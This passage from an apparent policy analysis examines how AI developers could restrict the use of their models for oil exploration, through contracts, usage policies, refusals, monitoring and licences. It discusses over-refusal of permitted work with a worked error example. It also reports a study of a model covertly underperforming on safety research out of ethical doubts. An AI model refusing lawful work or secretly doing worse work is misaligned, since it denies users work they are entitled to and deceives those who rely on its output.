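Developers still review some uses they consider sensitive in advance. OpenAI's customers need its approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers can apply for looser safeguards for some cybersecurity and life sciences work. Microsoft sells certain AI services only to registered customers it has approved. Any of these companies could also require approval for oil exploration. They would have to hold their resellers to the same rule, because customers can get the models through them. ADNOC, for example, had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft before it signed with OpenAI.

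Declining custom work, as Google promised to do in 2020, requires less checking because a developer's staff know when they are building a drilling model.

A contract can be more precise than either. Mistral could, for instance, license a reservoir model to an oil company only for planning CO2 storage. OpenAI's exceptions to its policies are similarly limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. The developer would need a way to check that the customer kept to the limit, such as a yearly audit of which sites it had studied. The customer would also have to accept the limit, and a company offering €100 million is in a strong position to refuse.

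Adding a limit later is harder. Mistral AI's (2026) standard terms for customers who run its models on their own computers let a customer object to a change in the terms that seriously disadvantages it. The customer can then keep the old terms for a year or until its current order ends, whichever comes first. Large customers may negotiate stronger protection.

### What the usage policies forbid

A usage policy sets rules for all of a developer's customers. OpenAI makes its policy part of the contract through its *Business Terms*. The current version of the policy took effect on 20 November 2026, 18 days after OpenAI signed its agreement with ADNOC. Anthropic's policy took effect eight days before OpenAI's. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers its generative AI, and separate rules cover its cloud. Microsoft revised its code of conduct for AI services in April 2025.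 Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) has since had only minor edits, such as a new form for reporting violations, according to *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

None of these documents contains a rule against environmental damage. The closest rules concern other dangers.

| Developer | Closest rule | Why it leaves room for oil extraction |
|---|---|---|
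| OpenAI | People must review high-stakes automated actions in areas such as critical infrastructure | An engineer can review a drilling plan and approve it |
| Anthropic | A qualified person must be able to stop industrial equipment that AI controls | The rule concerns accidents, not the product |
| Google | No illegal activity | Oil extraction is usually legal |
| Microsoft | No use that can harm "individuals, organizations, or society" | Microsoft itself sells AI to oil producers |
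| Mistral AI | No content related to running critical energy infrastructure | The aim seems to be preventing physical harm, and the policy doesn't cover customers' own computers |

ConductAtlas notes that the latest version of Anthropic's policy has a new sentence stating that its prohibitions "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", as long as the use itself follows the rules. Anthropic could still forbid planning new oil wells without contradicting this, because the ban would apply to that use by any customer. The word "environmental" appears in the policy only in a ban on making biological or chemical agents persist longer.

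Anthropic's rules for physical equipment would affect some oilfield tools. If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, opened and closed valves on a well without human approval, a qualified person would have to be able to watch the equipment and stop it. The equipment, or a controller that works independently of Claude, would also have to enforce the pressure limits. These requirements would not apply to a drilling plan that a qualified engineer reviews before anyone acts on it. The rules extend to "diffuse or indirect harms", such as food poisoning from a factory, but only where a fault causes the harm. They therefore do not cover the global warming that an oil well contributes to when it works as intended.

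Mistral's clause could affect more of the industry if applied literally, because a pipeline or a large gas plant may well count as critical energy infrastructure. But the clause lists such work beside weapons development as an activity with a high risk of physical harm, and searching for a new oil field is different from operating one. Mistral also writes that technology should be "as neutral as possible", which makes a broad reading unlikely.

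AI developers already forbid some legal uses of their tools. OpenAI prohibits using its services for real-money gambling, political campaigning and lobbying, all of which are lawful in many countries. It also has detailed rules against using its models' output to train competing models, including scores and corrections used in training. OpenAI could therefore write a rule about oil exploration, but it would have to decide, for example, whether the rule covered a gas well that also supplied a town's heating, or a survey for both oil and CO2 storage sites.

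*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to address certain risks but sets no equivalent duties for environmental harm from the use of AI. The paper describes commitments by a whole sector as more promising than those by single companies.

### A request to plan an oil well

Developers also train their models to refuse some requests. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks the instructions a model may receive. Fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's other instructions, then those of the business that builds the product, and then those of the person using it. The fixed rules mostly keep models from contributing to catastrophic risks, directly causing physical harm, breaking the law or undermining this ranking.

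Within those limits, a model should do what the business asks. OpenAI does not want it to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would violate the Model Spec if it first asked the user to justify the business ethically.

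How these rules apply to an oil well is open to interpretation, but they most likely mean that a model should plan a lawful well for an oil company without objecting. The severe harms that OpenAI lists are things like weapons, terrorism and mass surveillance, and one well adds very little to the world's warming, though it could be argued that burning its oil contributes to a catastrophic risk. The tobacco example is an imperfect guide because smokers choose to smoke and suffer much of the harm themselves, whereas climate change harms many people who had no part in the decision to drill.

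On the same reading, the model could still make smaller choices that help the climate. OpenAI wants agents to limit side effects and disrupt people other than the user as little as possible. If two plans would produce the same oil at the same cost, an agent could reasonably recommend the one with less flaring. It could also warn that a future carbon price might make the well unprofitable, because the company would want to know. But it should not sacrifice oil production to reduce emissions unless the company had asked it to.

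Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It says Claude should treat a business customer somewhat like a fairly trusted employer and follow reasonable instructions without needing an explanation. If an instruction could hurt other people, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it would affect. It should also consider how much difference its help would make and whether it would cause the harm directly or contribute to it indirectly. Claude may openly decline a task, but it should not do worse work while pretending to do its best.

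For an oil well, these considerations conflict. Burning the oil will almost certainly cause some warming, which will last for centuries and affect people everywhere. But a single well causes a tiny part of total warming, the company's engineers could probably plan it without Claude, and other people decide whether to drill it and burn the oil. Claude would therefore probably help. This too is only a reading of the text, and a model might decide differently. Still, a refusal would be easier to defend under Anthropic's constitution than under OpenAI's Model Spec.

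### Why refusal by the model is a doubtful control

OpenAI acknowledges that a conversation rarely reveals a user's full situation or what the user will do with the model's answer. An engineer who asks how thick a steel pipe must be at 3 kilometres underground may be drilling for oil, geothermal heat or CO2 storage. An oil company can also divide a field plan into questions about rock, equipment and costs without mentioning a new well. The company could then get most of the help it wanted even from a model that refused every request to "plan an oil field".

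A stricter model would also refuse more of the work that reduces harm. Suppose an oil company's staff send 1,000 requests, 200 about extracting more oil and 800 about repairs, leaks, plugging old wells or storing CO2. The model refuses 90% of the extraction requests and, by mistake, 10% of the others. That makes 180 extraction requests and 80 others, so almost a third of its refusals block work the developer wanted to help with. The company could then take the 180 refused extraction requests to another model.

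The developer could measure both kinds of error with matched requests. It would ask the model to plan an oil well and a geothermal well with the same depth, rock and equipment, then compare how often the model refused and how good its plans were. OpenAI has published a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, but designed it to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. A developer would need many more examples to learn how its model treats one industry.

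The quality of the plans matters because a model might do poor work instead of refusing openly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) found that one of its models did worse on some safety research without saying so, and associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts.

Similar behaviour would be dangerous in the oil industry. An engineer might rely on a careless calculation of the pressure in a well, which could cause a blowout that killed workers and polluted the sea. After an open refusal, the engineer at least knows to get the calculation done elsewhere. A developer that wants its technology kept out of oil extraction can say so in the contract, where the customer can see it before building anything that depends on the model.

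### Monitoring customers and cutting them off

Google's *Abuse monitoring* explains how the company enforces its policy for businesses that build products with its Gemini models. Automated systems scan for violations such as hate speech and dangerous content, and Google also checks some cases manually. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor use too. These systems look for prohibited uses, so they wouldn't ordinarily flag a drilling plan.

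With a new rule, the same systems could probably recognise many requests about oil wells, although they would have as much trouble as the model in telling an oil well from a geothermal one. Oil companies would also object if a supplier's staff could read about the companies' unannounced discoveries. A developer could avoid some of this conflict by having software count requests by purpose and showing its staff only the totals. The totals would show the developer how much of its business involved extraction, but they would not stop any particular use.

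If a developer finds a violation, it can end the customer's access. Anthropic can first warn the customer or slow or limit its use. Microsoft may, at its "sole discretion", cut off customers it considers to have broken its code of conduct. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". "Anyone else" could include people harmed by climate change, but OpenAI is unlikely to interpret it that way so soon after agreeing to help ADNOC plan oil fields.

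Cutting off a customer prevents only future use. If an oil company has already used a model to choose 20 drilling sites, it can still drill at all of them. It can also prepare for a cutoff by designing its software to work with several models.

Suddenly cutting off a customer's access could be dangerous where AI controls equipment. Anthropic's rules address part of this problem by requiring high-risk equipment to stop or remain in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. For planning tools, a developer could give notice before the cutoff to give the customer's engineers time to take over.

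### Models on the customer's own computers

A developer loses most of this control when it hands over a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without contacting the developer.

Mistral's rules depend on where the model runs. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers to follow its usage policy when they use its models on Mistral's own computers. The policy does not apply to models on a customer's or partner's computers, or to models that Mistral has released openly. If TotalEnergies runs its reservoir models on its own machines, Mistral's usage policy will not limit what it does with them, though the private contract between the companies might.

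Under Mistral's standard terms for such customers, those with a usage limit report their usage four times a year, for example by the number of users. Mistral can also audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, and ask for access to the customer's premises and computers. If it finds unauthorised use, it can charge additional fees or demand the destruction of unauthorised copies. These checks mainly protect Mistral's income and technology, so an auditor would have no reason to report authorised users for oil exploration unless the contract forbade it.

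Mistral can set rules for how these customers use its products when it chooses. The same standard terms require them to follow its usage policy when they use its audio products, and forbid cloning people's voices without consent. Mistral could add a similar clause about reservoir models, and an auditor with access to the customer's computers could check which fields the customer had used the models to study.

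When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it may not know who its users are. An oil company can retrain the model on its own well records and, with further training, remove most of the model's tendency to refuse. The developer can't recall the copies if it later changes its mind.

A developer that lets customers download a model can still attach conditions to its use. For instance, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids people to use a set of medical AI models for illegal or malicious purposes, or to let others do so. The ban also covers models derived from the originals. A developer could similarly write a licence that forbids oil exploration.

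Licences that prohibit certain uses are difficult to enforce. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use, which its licence prohibited. Meta called the use unauthorised, but the researchers already had the model's weights.

Courts have upheld conditions in open-source software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court ruled that a person who broke such conditions could be liable for copyright infringement. This may not work for model weights, because a computer produces them during training and copyright may not protect them. It is also unclear whether any court has enforced a limit on how people may use published weights. The developer would have to discover the violation first, and an oil company has little reason to disclose which model it used to choose a drilling site.

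### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows what can happen when a developer insists on limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on fully autonomous weapons by designating the company a supply-chain risk (ConductAtlas, 2026), which can make it harder for government agencies to buy its products.

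Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

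Anthropic's position was in some ways stronger than that of a developer trying to limit oil extraction. It objected to two uses that it could describe in a sentence, and its public policy already restricted weapons and surveillance. A developer that signed an oil contract without limits and asked for them later would have neither advantage. But an ordinary oil company can only take its business elsewhere, since it can't label its supplier a national security risk.

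A state-owned company such as ADNOC may have more ways to respond to a refusal than a private one, and OpenAI or Anthropic would have to consider Abu Dhabi's investments in them before refusing ADNOC's work.

The September ruling may also affect how other customers think about control. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An oil company could similarly worry that the supplier of its field planner might restrict it or switch it off. The company would then have a reason to insist on running the model on its own computers, as Mistral already allows. If it did, the developer could no longer monitor the customer or cut it off.
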